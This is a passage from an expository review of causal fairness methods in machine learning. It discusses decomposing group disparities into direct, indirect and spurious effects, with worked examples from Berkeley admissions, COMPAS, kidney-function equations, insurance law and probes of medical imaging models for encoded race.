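This model has no common causes, so the spurious effect is zero. The direct effect is also zero, because treating the women as men would not change any department's decision. If the women chose departments as men do, their admission rate would rise from 45% to 59%, so the indirect effect is −14 points. The formula gives a group difference of 0 − (−14) − 0 = 14 points.

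Plečko and Bareinboim then imagine that rejected applicants sue and hire analysts who propose another model, in which every department admits 10% of women and 24% of men. The direct effect is now 14 percentage points and the indirect effect is zero.

| Admission rate, women / men | Arts | Sciences | Whole university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap through choice of department | 10% / 10% | 80% / 80% | 45% / 59% |
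| Gap through direct preference | 10% / 24% | 10% / 24% | 10% / 24% |

A gap can also combine direct and indirect effects. It equals α + λβ, where α is the advantage that departments give to men, λ is the difference between the shares of men and women who choose science, and β is the advantage of applying to science. In the model without direct preference, this is 0 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, but the two effects could also each contribute half of the same gap.

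A direct effect would mean that the university preferred men to women who had applied to the same department. This is disparate treatment under US law, and Plečko and Bareinboim regard it as plain discrimination. The indirect effect is harder to judge. A university may reasonably admit applicants department by department, but in the model women avoid science because of social pressure, and someone might object to a system that lets this pressure affect who is admitted. The relevant legal doctrine is disparate impact, which covers neutral rules that disadvantage one group.

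### Why "spurious" and "illegitimate" are separate questions

Makhlouf and colleagues use a hypothetical system for firing teachers to show what a spurious effect can hide. The attribute is whether a teacher's class was weak or strong at the start of the year. School location is a common cause. Half of the schools are in rich areas, where 80% of classes are strong, and half are in poor areas, where 80% are weak.

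| Share of teachers the system fires | Strong class | Weak class |
|---|---|---|
| Rich area | 6.75% | 25% |
| Poor area | 2% | 1% |
| All schools | 5.8% | 5.8% |

The overall rates are equal, so independence holds. But 80% of teachers with strong classes work in rich areas, where the system fires 25% of teachers with weak classes, compared with 1% elsewhere. If their classes had been weak, the system would have fired 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 1% = 20.2% of them. It actually fires 5.8%, so with strong classes as x₀, the direct effect is 20.2 − 5.8 = 14.4 points. The spurious effect is the difference between the same 20.2% and the 5.8% of teachers with weak classes who are actually fired, which is also 14.4 points. The formula gives 14.4 − 0 − 14.4 = 0. Makhlouf and colleagues average over all teachers instead and find rates of 13% with weak classes and 4.4% with strong ones, a smaller difference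 in the same direction.

A spurious effect may be acceptable or not, depending on what produces it. In an example by Plečko and Bareinboim, a company hires accountants by their test scores. Women do better than men of the same age, and older candidates do better than younger ones, but the women who apply are younger on average. The indirect effect of gender through the test and the spurious effect through age are 14 points each and cancel out. The data do not show why the women are younger. The company might accept the spurious effect if women tend to leave accountancy early because they prefer another profession, but the effect could reasonably count as unfair if bad treatment drives them out.

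This vocabulary conflicts with common usage in machine learning, where calling a correlation spurious often means a model should not use it. In causal fairness analysis, a model may be free to use a spurious effect, while a direct causal effect, such as a preference for male applicants, may be discriminatory. A direct effect can also be harmless or even useful, as when age itself raises the risk of a disease. Deciding which causal paths a medical model may use requires medical and ethical judgement.

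"Direct" also means only that an effect does not pass through any recorded intermediate variable. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) examined a standard income dataset in which women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income. Under the causal diagram it adopted, the direct effect accounted for about 16 of these points. Some of this direct effect could run through circumstances the dataset leaves out. Similarly, if a hospital doesn't record heart failure, the path from age through heart failure to effusion becomes part of the direct effect of age.

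### Business necessity

The user of a fairness method has to decide which of the three effects may remain. US discrimination law allows employers to use some variables that disadvantage a group if they are relevant to the job, a justification called business necessity. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) turns this into a yes-or-no choice for each effect. If the user forbids an effect, the attribute must have no such effect on the model's predictions. If the user permits it, the effect on the predictions must equal the effect on the real outcome. Earlier work required forbidden effects to be zero but set no limit on permitted ones, so a model could exaggerate them.

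Plečko and Bareinboim apply the rules to COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether people would reoffend within two years. They imagine a court that permits the spurious effect, which runs through age and sex, but forbids the direct effect of race and the indirect effect through earlier offences and the current charge. They also build their own predictor from data adjusted to remove the forbidden effects. The rows in the table are signed so that they add up to the gap between non-white and white defendants.

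| Contribution in percentage points | Actual reoffending | COMPAS | Adjusted predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (forbidden) | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Indirect (forbidden) | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Spurious (permitted) | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

COMPAS violates the prohibitions on both causal effects, direct and indirect. Its direct effect is distinguishable from zero, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Neither causal effect is distinguishable from zero in the adjusted predictor. The spurious effect is legitimate here, because in both sets of predictions it does not differ detectably from the spurious effect on actual reoffending.

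Plečko and Bareinboim call the imaginary court's choice arbitrary, and a different court could reach a different verdict from the same numbers. In *Fair Enough?*, Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that a demand for fair algorithms means almost nothing until society has made such choices. They say that what justifies unequal treatment is one of the questions still open.

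The choice also determines which group criterion a model should approach. Forbidding all three effects leads to statistical parity, another name for independence. Permitting all three leads to predictive parity, which corresponds to sufficiency. Other choices fall in between. Plečko and Bareinboim tested this on the COMPAS data by removing the direct effect and varying whether they also removed the indirect and spurious effects. Predictions came closest to statistical parity and were furthest from predictive parity when they removed both. Keeping both had the opposite result and gave more accurate predictions. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) also defines a fair predictor using causal versions of the two criteria.

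This gives the user a reason to prefer one of the two criteria, or a compromise, for a particular decision, but it does not make them compatible. Matching every permitted effect does not guarantee predictive parity either. Suppose that 20% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have effusion, that the whole difference is a direct effect of age, and that the hospital permits it. A model that flags a random 20% of older patients and a random 10% of younger ones reproduces this effect. But 20% of the older patients it flags have effusion, compared with 10% of the younger ones, so it fails predictive parity. Its flags also don't help identify which patients within each age group have effusion. A score that equals the true probability of the outcome given all the recorded variables would match the effects and satisfy predictive parity.

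### Weak and strong business necessity

Turning a score into a decision can enlarge a permitted effect. Plečko and Bareinboim give an example in *Mind the Gap* (2024), a different paper from the *Mind the Gap* with the CelebA counts. A company has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants, and gender is its new model's only input. The best possible score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. If the company hires everyone with a score of at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women. Two points of the resulting 100-point gap come from the earlier decisions and 98 from the threshold.

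For a score S and a threshold t, they define the margin complement M as the change that the threshold makes to a person's score:

M = 1 − S if S ≥ t, and M = −S otherwise

The gap in decisions is then the gap in S plus the gap in M, and the formula for direct, indirect and spurious effects applies to each. This leads to three possible rules for an effect:

| Status of the effect | Effect on the score | Effect added by the threshold |
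|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Zero | Zero |
| Weak business necessity | Same as on the real outcome | Zero |
| Strong business necessity | Same as on the real outcome | No limit |

Strong business necessity constrains the model less than weak business necessity does, because "strong" describes the justification. In the Berkeley model without direct preference, a program might admit everyone whose chance of admission was at least 50%. It would then accept all science applicants and no arts applicants, admitting 70% of the men and 50% of the women. The gap due to choice of department would grow from 14 to 20 points, an increase that strong business necessity would allow but weak business necessity would not.

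*Mind the Gap* also returns to COMPAS, with a hypothetical court that permits both the indirect and the spurious effect. The direct effect of race on the score is still a violation. Plečko and Bareinboim are not concerned that the indirect effect is smaller on the score than on actual reoffending. But their definition requires a permitted effect to be equal on both, so a strict reading would count this difference as a violation too.

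A medical example in the same paper uses intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The model selects half of the patients for closer monitoring, choosing those most likely to die in hospital or stay in intensive care for more than ten days. The attribute is race, the common causes are age, sex and chronic illness, and the intermediate variables include the diagnosis and measures of how ill the patient is. The direct effect made Black patients less likely than white patients to be selected, while the indirect and spurious effects made them more likely. A single figure for the gap would not show these opposing effects. The threshold added to all three effects.

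### What data alone cannot show

Group rates alone cannot separate the effects, because the two Berkeley models produce the same gap through different effects. Records of which department each person applied to would distinguish those two models, since men and women have equal admission rates within departments in only one of them. But two causal models can produce the same joint distribution of all recorded variables and still have different effects.

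Suppose a bank approves 80% of loan applications from one district and 10% from another, whatever the applicant's religion. In one religious group, 70% of applicants live in the first district, and in the other 50% do, so the gap is again 14 points. If people choose where to live partly because of their religion, the district is an intermediate variable and the whole gap is an indirect effect. If the place where families settled influenced their religion, the district is a common cause and the whole gap is spurious. Both accounts predict the same number of people for every combination of religion, district and decision, so more data of the same kind could not show which is right. Plečko and Bareinboim cite the causal hierarchy theorem, a general result that observed data alone almost never determine what would have happened in hypothetical cases.

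The Standard Fairness Model supplies the missing assumptions. If it holds, an analyst can calculate the two hypothetical rates by summing over all values z of the common causes and w of the intermediate variables:

P(y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀) = Σ P(y | x₁, z, w) P(w | x₀, z) P(z | x₀)

P(y(x₁) | x₀) = Σ P(y | x₁, z, w) P(w | x₁, z) P(z | x₀)

Every term on the right-hand side is a frequency in the data. To estimate them, the analyst needs people from both groups at the relevant values of z and w, a condition called positivity.

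The most demanding assumption is that, apart from the link between X and Z, no unrecorded variable affects two of the four groups of variables. Suppose, in an invented variation on Berkeley, that 40 of every 100 women and 40 of every 100 men are well prepared, but preparation is not recorded. All the well-prepared applicants apply to science, as do 10 of the other women and 30 of the other men, so 80% of the women in science are well prepared but only 57% of the men. If the science departments admit 80% of women and 80% of men, and the arts departments also admit both at equal rates, the formulas give a direct effect of zero. But if good preparation improves an applicant's chances, equal rates in science are possible only if the departments favour some men over equally well-prepared women.

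The data must also represent the population of interest. In the earlier town example, the gap of about 25 points between age groups came entirely from who was X-rayed. If no common causes or intermediate variables were recorded, the formula would count that gap as a direct effect of age.

When hidden common causes are likely, researchers can sometimes calculate a range for each effect instead of a single value. A deeper objection is that it's unclear what it would mean for the same person to have had another race or gender. Regoli and colleagues list treating human attributes as causes among their open problems. Plečko and Bareinboim reply that nobody intends to change these attributes and that the hypothetical cases are used only to separate the ways a difference arises.

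Even a correct estimate of zero does not show that a path is inactive, because effects can cancel out within a group. In another hiring example by Plečko and Bareinboim, young women are 20 percentage points less likely to get the job than young men, and older women are 20 points more likely to get it than older men. The direct effect is zero when averaged over all applicants, but 3.6 points when averaged over the women, who are younger than the men in this example. The 20-point effects appear only when each age group is estimated separately. Even with the whole causal diagram, researchers usually cannot determine the effect on a particular individual, because they cannot observe the same person with both values of the attribute.

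## Deciding which effects of a sensitive attribute are legitimate

An analyst who knows the size of each effect of age or race still has to decide which effects a model may reproduce. Under the business necessity doctrine, a court or an employer makes that choice with little guidance. For medical images, *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the analyst first work out how the attribute came to be associated with the label, then judge whether a model should keep that association, and only then choose a fairness measure and a method of correction.

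### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

The procedure starts from the condition that Jones and Glocker use to define an unbiased dataset: the attribute features of an image (X_A) add nothing to what its disease structures (X_Z) reveal about the label Y. Jones and colleagues call this the "no-bias" condition and write it as an independence:

Y ⊥ X_A | X_Z

The disease itself, Z, is hidden, and it affects both the image and the label. The condition fails when some path connects the attribute A to the disease, to its appearance or to the label:

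- In a prevalence disparity, the disease is more common in one group, so P(Z | A) depends on A.
- In a presentation disparity, the same disease looks different in different groups, so P(X_Z | Z, A) depends on A.
- In an annotation disparity, people with the same disease get different labels, so P(Y | Z, A) depends on A.

Each disparity can arise because the attribute has a causal effect or because of how people entered the dataset. Jones and colleagues give a fair and an unfair example of each.

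In their example of a fair prevalence disparity, a model predicts patients' outcomes from brain scans. Age is a recognized risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so the model should use signs of age in the scan. Developers may even need to supply the patient's age if the scan doesn't reveal it well enough. In the unfair example, a model predicts biopsy results from pictures of skin lesions. Racial groups differ in their access to dermatology clinics, and the dataset includes only patients who reach a clinic. The disease therefore seems more or less common in a group than it is, and a model trained on these patients will diagnose it too often or too rarely elsewhere.

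Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density, so this presentation disparity is fair. An unfair disparity can arise in ultrasound when referral policies lead doctors in one region to scan patients earlier in the disease than doctors in another. A model can recognize the region from traces of the scanner and learn a different appearance of the disease for each region. Even when a disparity is fair, the disease may be harder to see in one group, so a gap in error rates is weak evidence of a fault in the model.

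Jones and colleagues give examples of a fair and an unfair annotation disparity. In the fair example, doctors consider age when diagnosing osteoporosis because it resembles other bone diseases, and how common each disease is depends on age. Two patients with the same features on a CT scan may therefore get different diagnoses if one is much older. A model may legitimately copy this practice if the hospital that adopts the model diagnoses in the same way. In the unfair example, a language model labels chest X-rays based on radiologists' reports. It is more accurate in English than in Spanish, so patients in some places get worse labels.

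### Would the path remain in an unbiased setting?

Jones and colleagues suggest telling fair paths from unfair ones by imagining an unbiased setting in which the model will be used. A path that would disappear there is probably unfair. For example, the link between age and Alzheimer's disease would remain, but errors in reading Spanish reports would not. The fairest model is then the one that performs best in the imagined setting, which turns a question about fairness into one about distribution shift.

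The rule is easy to apply when a path comes from a local accident, but harder when it comes from a widespread injustice. Unequal access to dermatologists exists in many places, so the path in the skin example may well be present at the next hospital. If "setting" means the hospitals that will use the model, the rule wrongly approves this path. The word "unbiased" excludes it only if the analyst has already decided that unequal access is a bias. A legitimate path can also disappear. If a new drug prevented heart failure in old age, the link between age and effusion would weaken, but that would not make its earlier use unfair.

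Jones and colleagues call the rule simplistic and also ask whether a known biological mechanism explains the difference and whether a medical ethicist would accept the use of the attribute. The answer to the biological question is also not enough to decide whether an effect is legitimate. If polluted air gives the residents of a poor district more lung disease, the cause is unjust, but the residents are still sicker, and a model that ignored their higher risk would miss some cases.

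For diagnosis, a more useful question is whether a path changes who is ill or only who is recorded as ill. Ageing and pollution change who is ill, while unequal access to clinics and careless labelling can distort the record without changing anyone's health. But this question doesn't settle which uses of a prediction are legitimate. A hospital could use the higher risk in the polluted district to offer its residents more scans, and an insurer could use it to charge them more.

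### Why fair and unfair cases look alike in the data

According to Jones and colleagues, nobody could tell the fair example from the unfair one in any of the three pairs by looking at the data alone. Suppose radiologists label 20% of older patients and 15% of younger patients as having effusion. The disease may be less common in younger patients, or 20% of both groups may have it and radiologists may overlook a quarter of the cases in younger patients.

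An analyst may not be able to settle this from the images. If radiologists label a faint shadow positive less often in younger patients, they could be missing disease, or the shadow could more often be harmless at that age. Both explanations fit the data, as in the earlier bank loan example, so the analyst would need other evidence, such as ultrasound examinations of a sample of patients from both groups.

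Even with the correct causal diagram, someone has to judge whether a model may use an effect of a sensitive attribute. Two cases from outside medical imaging show how people have made that judgement when the attribute helped prediction.

### Race in estimates of kidney function

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid that the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly takes hours, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. High creatinine in the blood suggests that the kidneys are filtering poorly, but people with more muscle also produce more creatinine.

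In the studies behind the older equations, Black participants had a higher measured GFR on average than other participants of the same age, sex and creatinine level. An equation from 1999 therefore multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.18, and its 2009 successor by 1.159. Researchers suggested that the difference arose because Black people had more muscle, though the evidence for this was weak. In the terms of Jones and colleagues, this is a presentation disparity, because the same kidney function goes with different creatinine levels in different groups.

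For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation is

GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

and the 2021 equation that replaced it is

GFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The older equation gave a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4 an estimated GFR of 63 if he was Black and 54 if he was not. The newer equation gives 58 in either case. A GFR that stays below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease, so a Black man whose creatinine stays at this level now meets the definition, which he did not under the older equation.

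In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the 2021 equation, compared the estimates with measured GFR. The errors in the table are medians, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, leaving the race term out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
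| 2021, developed without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The race term improved accuracy, since leaving it out of the 2009 equation nearly doubled the typical error for Black participants. The 2021 equation's error for Black participants is about as large as the original 2009 equation's, but in the opposite direction, and its error for everyone else is larger. The difference between the two groups' errors grew from 3.2 with the original equation to 7.5 with the 2021 equation.

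A task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology nevertheless recommended the new equation in 2021. It argued that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for biology, and that one multiplier ignores the diversity among Black patients. Critics also pointed out that the race term delayed when Black patients could start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant. Patients in the United States can start once their GFR falls to 20, but under the 2009 equation a Black patient qualified only when the estimate without the multiplier had fallen to 17.3. The US transplant network later required hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost.

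Defenders of the race term replied that underestimating kidney function is also harmful. Doctors may lower a drug's dose, withhold the drug, or turn away a healthy kidney donor. Chi-yuan Hsu and colleagues found in 2021 that leaving race out of creatinine equations caused systematic errors, even after they adjusted for muscle mass and other influences on creatinine. But they also found that estimates based on the blood protein cystatin C were about as accurate without race as creatinine estimates that included it.

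The accuracy figures show that race carried information in these samples, but not that it was the only source of that information. Cystatin C testing considerably weakens the case for the race term, and the task force called for wider use of the test. The choice is harder where a laboratory can measure only creatinine, because doctors must weigh late treatment for some patients against unnecessary restrictions for others.

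### Sex in insurance premiums

A 2004 European Union law required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let member states exempt insurers if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the exemption. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down in March 2011, with effect from 21 December 2012.

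The court did not dispute the statistics. It reasoned that the law was meant to make premiums equal and treated men and women as comparable for that purpose, so an exemption without a time limit defeated that purpose and violated the right to equal treatment. Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the court, argued more broadly that sex is merely a proxy for influences such as work and habits, which are harder to record, and that nobody would accept premiums based on race.

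Suppose the yearly claims of young drivers average €900 for men and €500 for women. With equal numbers of each, a single premium of €700 covers the claims, but women pay €200 more than their group costs the insurer. Insurers could fairly object that a single premium matches each group's expected claims less accurately. Supporters of the single premium could argue that a careful young man should not have to pay for the accidents of other men.

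The deployment rule would have allowed insurers to use sex, since the difference in claims would remain in any realistic market. The court ruled on who should bear a cost, and the accuracy of a prediction does not determine who should. The European Commission later advised that insurers may still use factors that correlate with sex, such as a car's engine size, if these affect the risk in their own right. The result roughly forbids a direct effect of sex while permitting some indirect ones.

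### Whether race and sex can be causes

Sorting an attribute's effects into permitted and forbidden ones assumes that the attribute has separate effects. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) deny this for sex and race. Causal diagrams require modularity, which means that someone could in principle change one causal mechanism without altering the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give the example of a diagram in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass and to believe that the pope is infallible. If the diagram were modular, all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing the meaning of "Catholic" or its other effects. But they argue that these practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is, much as hydrogen is part of water, rather than effects of it.

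Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the same reasoning to admissions at Berkeley. The usual diagram treats women's choice of department as an effect of sex. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in society. If men and women chose departments in the same way, sex would mean something different, and it is unclear what admission rates in that world would show about discrimination in this one. They conclude that the distinction between direct and indirect effects has little moral basis. They would instead describe the social facts that make up a category and then debate which ways of treating its members are wrong.

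Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, question whether it makes sense to ask how a model would have treated the same person with another race. Their example is Nora, a Latina applicant whom a university rejects. To ask whether it would have admitted her if she were not Latina, an analyst has to say what race is. If race is a biological trait, it's easy to imagine switching it, but this view is scientifically outdated. If race is a position in society, changing it would change much else about Nora, and the answer may depend on which of her other characteristics the analyst holds fixed. Kasirzadeh and Smart do not rule out such questions, but they ask anyone who poses them to state which account of race they use, whom they consulted about it, what they hold fixed and what harm the account might do.

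Defenders of causal analysis point to experiments that seem to detect discrimination without changing anyone's race. In a study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, employers received résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more calls for interviews. Weinberger (2023) argues in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that the experiment changes a signal of race, which is enough to test how employers respond to race. Whether a name counts as a signal of race is partly a social and moral question, but the test works even if race is socially constructed. Weinberger limits the argument to cases in which a person or institution detects someone's race.

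*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) answers the objection about modularity more directly. A bird that has learned to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one. Nobody can change the object from red to blue without also changing its exact shade, yet redness still causes the pecking. "Red" and "crimson" describe the same colour at two levels of detail. Mossé and colleagues propose that race has the same relation to a person's appearance, ancestry and social circumstances. The modularity problem arises only if an analyst puts both levels into one diagram.

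Their solution needs an assumption they call causal consistency: every detailed change that amounts to the same change of race must have about the same effect on the outcome. For the résumé study, this implies

P(call | race 1) − P(call | race 2) = P(call | résumé 1) − P(call | résumé 2)

where the researcher sets the race or the résumé in each case. The equation fails if changing a name captures only part of what race means to an employer. Mossé and colleagues accept that analysts still have to make value judgements about which comparison is relevant, and see it as an advantage that their model makes these explicit.

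In their later paper *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue that discrimination can be tested empirically, but that each test needs a theory of what race is and a theory of just treatment. Researchers who study prosecutors, for instance, often compare Black and white defendants with the same criminal record and income. If perceiving someone as Black includes forming beliefs about their record and income, holding these fixed removes part of the effect of race. A researcher may have a good moral reason to hold them fixed, perhaps that a criminal record is a fair ground for a charge, but the choice is not purely statistical.

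The dispute affects some causal claims more than others. The direct effect at Berkeley is how departments' decisions would change if the same application appeared to come from a man, a comparison like the one in the résumé study. The indirect effect is harder to defend because it depends on a hypothetical in which women choose departments as men do. In medicine, analysts can often avoid the problem by studying a specific factor, such as muscle mass or access to a clinic, without deciding whether race as a whole is a cause.

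### What each mistake costs

Removing a legitimate signal makes predictions less accurate. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove a version of this for methods that train a model to encode no information about an attribute. They define two aims for the resulting "fair" representation R_fair, where R is the representation of an ordinary model and I measures how much one thing reveals about another:

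Effective: I(A; R) > I(A; R_fair) = 0 in training

Harmless: I(Y; R_fair) = I(Y; X_Z, X_A) in use

The method is effective if it removes information about the attribute that an ordinary model would have encoded. It is harmless if the representation still contains as much information about the label as the whole image does. The proof assumes that an ordinary model encodes only what helps it predict the label. Such a model encodes the attribute only if the training data violate the no-bias condition, so the method can be effective only then. The fair representation can use only the disease structures, so the method is harmless only if the attribute features add no information about the label in the deployment data, which means that those data must satisfy the condition. If the training and deployment data come from the same distribution, the method cannot be both effective and harmless.

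Real networks may also encode useless information about an attribute, contrary to the assumption that they don't. That information could be removed without losing accuracy, but removing it would have no obvious benefit.

The researchers also trained 660 models on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, covering eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. When the training and test data came from the same distribution, removing the attribute left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups in every combination. The losses were largest where the attribute was hardest to read from the image. The researchers suggest that signs of the attribute and signs of disease overlap more in these images.

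Psychologists face a similar choice when they correct test scores for age. The Mini-Mental State Examination is a short test for cognitive impairment, and low scores are a warning sign. Healthy older people tend to score lower than healthy younger people, so a common correction replaces the raw score X with

Z = (X − mean score of healthy people of the same age) / (their standard deviation)

González-Pérez, Stensrud and Piccininni (2026), in *On the Choice of Using Raw or Demographically-Corrected Scores*, prove that the raw score can be a better classifier of impairment than the age-corrected one. If healthy people's scores fall with age, and the risk of impairment rises with age among people with the same score, the raw score detects at least as many impaired people at the same overall false-alarm rate. If one of these associations is reversed, the correction helps.

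Suppose a clinic tests 1,100 older people, 300 of them impaired, and 900 younger people, 100 of them impaired. In either age group, a threshold that flags 5% of healthy people catches 50% of the impaired, one that flags 10% catches 65%, and one that flags 15% catches 75%. The corrected score flags 10% of healthy people in both groups. The raw score flags 15% of healthy older people and 5% of healthy younger people.

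| | False alarms, older / younger | Cases caught, older / younger | Total cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 120 / 40 | 225 / 50 | 275 of 400 |
| Corrected score | 80 / 80 | 195 / 65 | 260 of 400 |

The raw score finds 15 more cases with the same total number of false alarms because it is less strict in the group where impairment is more common. But it gives 40 more healthy older people a false alarm and misses half of the impaired younger people. Supporters of correction want to prevent this kind of inequality, especially for people with little schooling, whose low scores may have nothing to do with impairment. González-Pérez and colleagues explain that a well-designed correction gives all groups the same false positive rate but does not guarantee equal true positive rates.

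They tested the theory on 1,317 people in OASIS-3, a study of ageing and dementia. The estimates favoured the raw score at four of five thresholds, but the advantage was statistically significant at only two. These two thresholds flagged 21% and 51% of the unimpaired participants, so the evidence is weaker for stricter thresholds, which produce fewer false positives. An analysis with stronger assumptions, including normally distributed scores, favoured the raw score at every false positive rate.

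Keeping an illegitimate signal mainly harms the group that the data misrepresent. Jones and Glocker describe an experiment in which researchers relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, then tested the resulting models on correct labels. When the groups were hard to tell apart in the images, with an AUC below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the models applied what they had learned from the other group's correct labels. As the groups became easier to tell apart, the models increasingly learned the wrong labels for the mislabelled group, and accuracy fell for that group while the other was mostly unaffected. A test set with the same labelling errors would have hidden this drop in accuracy.

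Removing a sensitive attribute may not repair a model, even when developers know that the signal is illegitimate. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning* also covers models trained on deliberately biased data and tested on the original data, which the researchers treated as unbiased. Removing the attribute helped the disadvantaged group when the bias was a presentation disparity and the attribute was easy to read from the image. It brought little benefit for prevalence and annotation disparities, and it made predictions substantially worse for both groups where the attribute was hard to read. *No Fair Lunch* suggests relabelling the images by a consistent standard to address unfair annotation disparities, but it identifies no general remedy for unfair presentation disparities except better data.

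## Measuring whether the model encodes the attribute

After deciding that a model should not use some effect of age or race, an analyst next checks whether the model encodes that attribute. The classifier uses only the model's internal representation, so its predictions cannot depend on a patient's age if the representation contains no information about age. The usual test is a probe, a small second classifier trained to predict the attribute from the representation.

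### How a probe works

A researcher probes a disease model in five steps:

1. Freeze the model, so that further training cannot change it.
2. Run each image through the model and save the representation. In DenseNet-121, a common image network, this is a list of 1,024 numbers.
3. Train a simple classifier to predict the attribute from these numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.
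4. Measure the probe's AUC on new patients. If images of the same patient appear in both training and testing, the probe may score well just by recognizing individuals.
5. Compare the AUC with a lower and an upper benchmark.

Like a linear probe, the disease model's own classifier usually takes a weighted sum, so the probe tests for the attribute in the form that this classifier could use most easily.

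A probe on an untrained network can beat the AUC of 0.5 that guessing gives, because the network's output still reflects the image. The same network with random weights is therefore a better lower benchmark than guessing. The upper benchmark is a network trained directly on the attribute, which shows roughly how much information about it the images contain. Some researchers also compare the probe with people. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a linear probe with three radiologists on 480 chest X-rays and found that the model encoded demographic information beyond human levels.

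### Predicting race from medical images

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that standard image networks can be trained to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task that radiologists widely believe they cannot do themselves. On chest X-rays, the AUCs were 0.97 to 0.99 for new patients from the same collection as the training data and 0.91 to 0.98 for patients from other collections. The networks did less well on chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

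Gichoya and colleagues then looked for a simple explanation. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together reached only 0.65. Among patients whose X-rays showed no finding, the image model's AUCs were still 0.91 to 0.95, so differences in recorded disease cannot account for the result. The researchers could not identify the image features responsible.

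Race may be harder to predict from other kinds of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted race less accurately, and their race predictions were unreliable at other institutions. The experiments suggested that the networks were inferring race from other characteristics that differed between racial groups.

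Researchers trained all these networks to predict race, so the results show that the images contain information about race but not whether a disease model extracts it. An earlier version of the X-ray study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), also included a probe. The researchers trained a network to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. They then froze the network and replaced its last layer with one that predicted race. The AUCs were 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for white patients.

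Banerjee and colleagues concluded that disease models are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions. In the 2022 version, they wrote that models appear to use this ability to produce different health outcomes for different groups. The probe supports only the claim that the representation contains the cues. None of the experiments tested whether the disease predictions depended on them.

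### Probing networks that had no reason to learn race

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, applied the same kind of probe to four networks to find out what such a result means. One was trained to detect disease in patients of all three groups, and another in white patients only. A third was trained only on everyday photographs from ImageNet, and the fourth had random weights. The table gives the AUCs for race on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford.

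| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The disease model encoded race hardly better than a network trained only on photographs. An AUC of 0.78 therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything about race from being trained to detect disease.

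The upper benchmark was a network trained on disease, race and sex together. On average, its AUCs were higher than the probes' by about 0.17 for race and 0.07 for sex. Glocker and colleagues argue that a disease model that had implicitly learned to recognize race would have come closer to the benchmark. This is a reasonable argument that the model doesn't rely heavily on race, but an AUC of 0.78 still means it has plenty of information about race that it could use.

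A probe can detect an attribute perfectly even when the attribute is irrelevant to the model's task. The researchers illustrate this with a network that represents each coloured shape by two numbers, x₁ and x₂. A shape is blue if x₁ + x₂ is positive and orange otherwise, and it is a circle if x₁ − x₂ is positive and a cross otherwise. Circles and crosses are equally common in each colour. A colour classifier needs both numbers, and a probe can use them to tell circles from crosses perfectly, but that distinction plays no part in the classifier's decision.

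Glocker and colleagues therefore call a positive probe result necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses an attribute. They compare the probe to a medical test that detects every case but has an unknown rate of false positives. However, a probe detects every case only if it is strong enough to find whatever the model uses.

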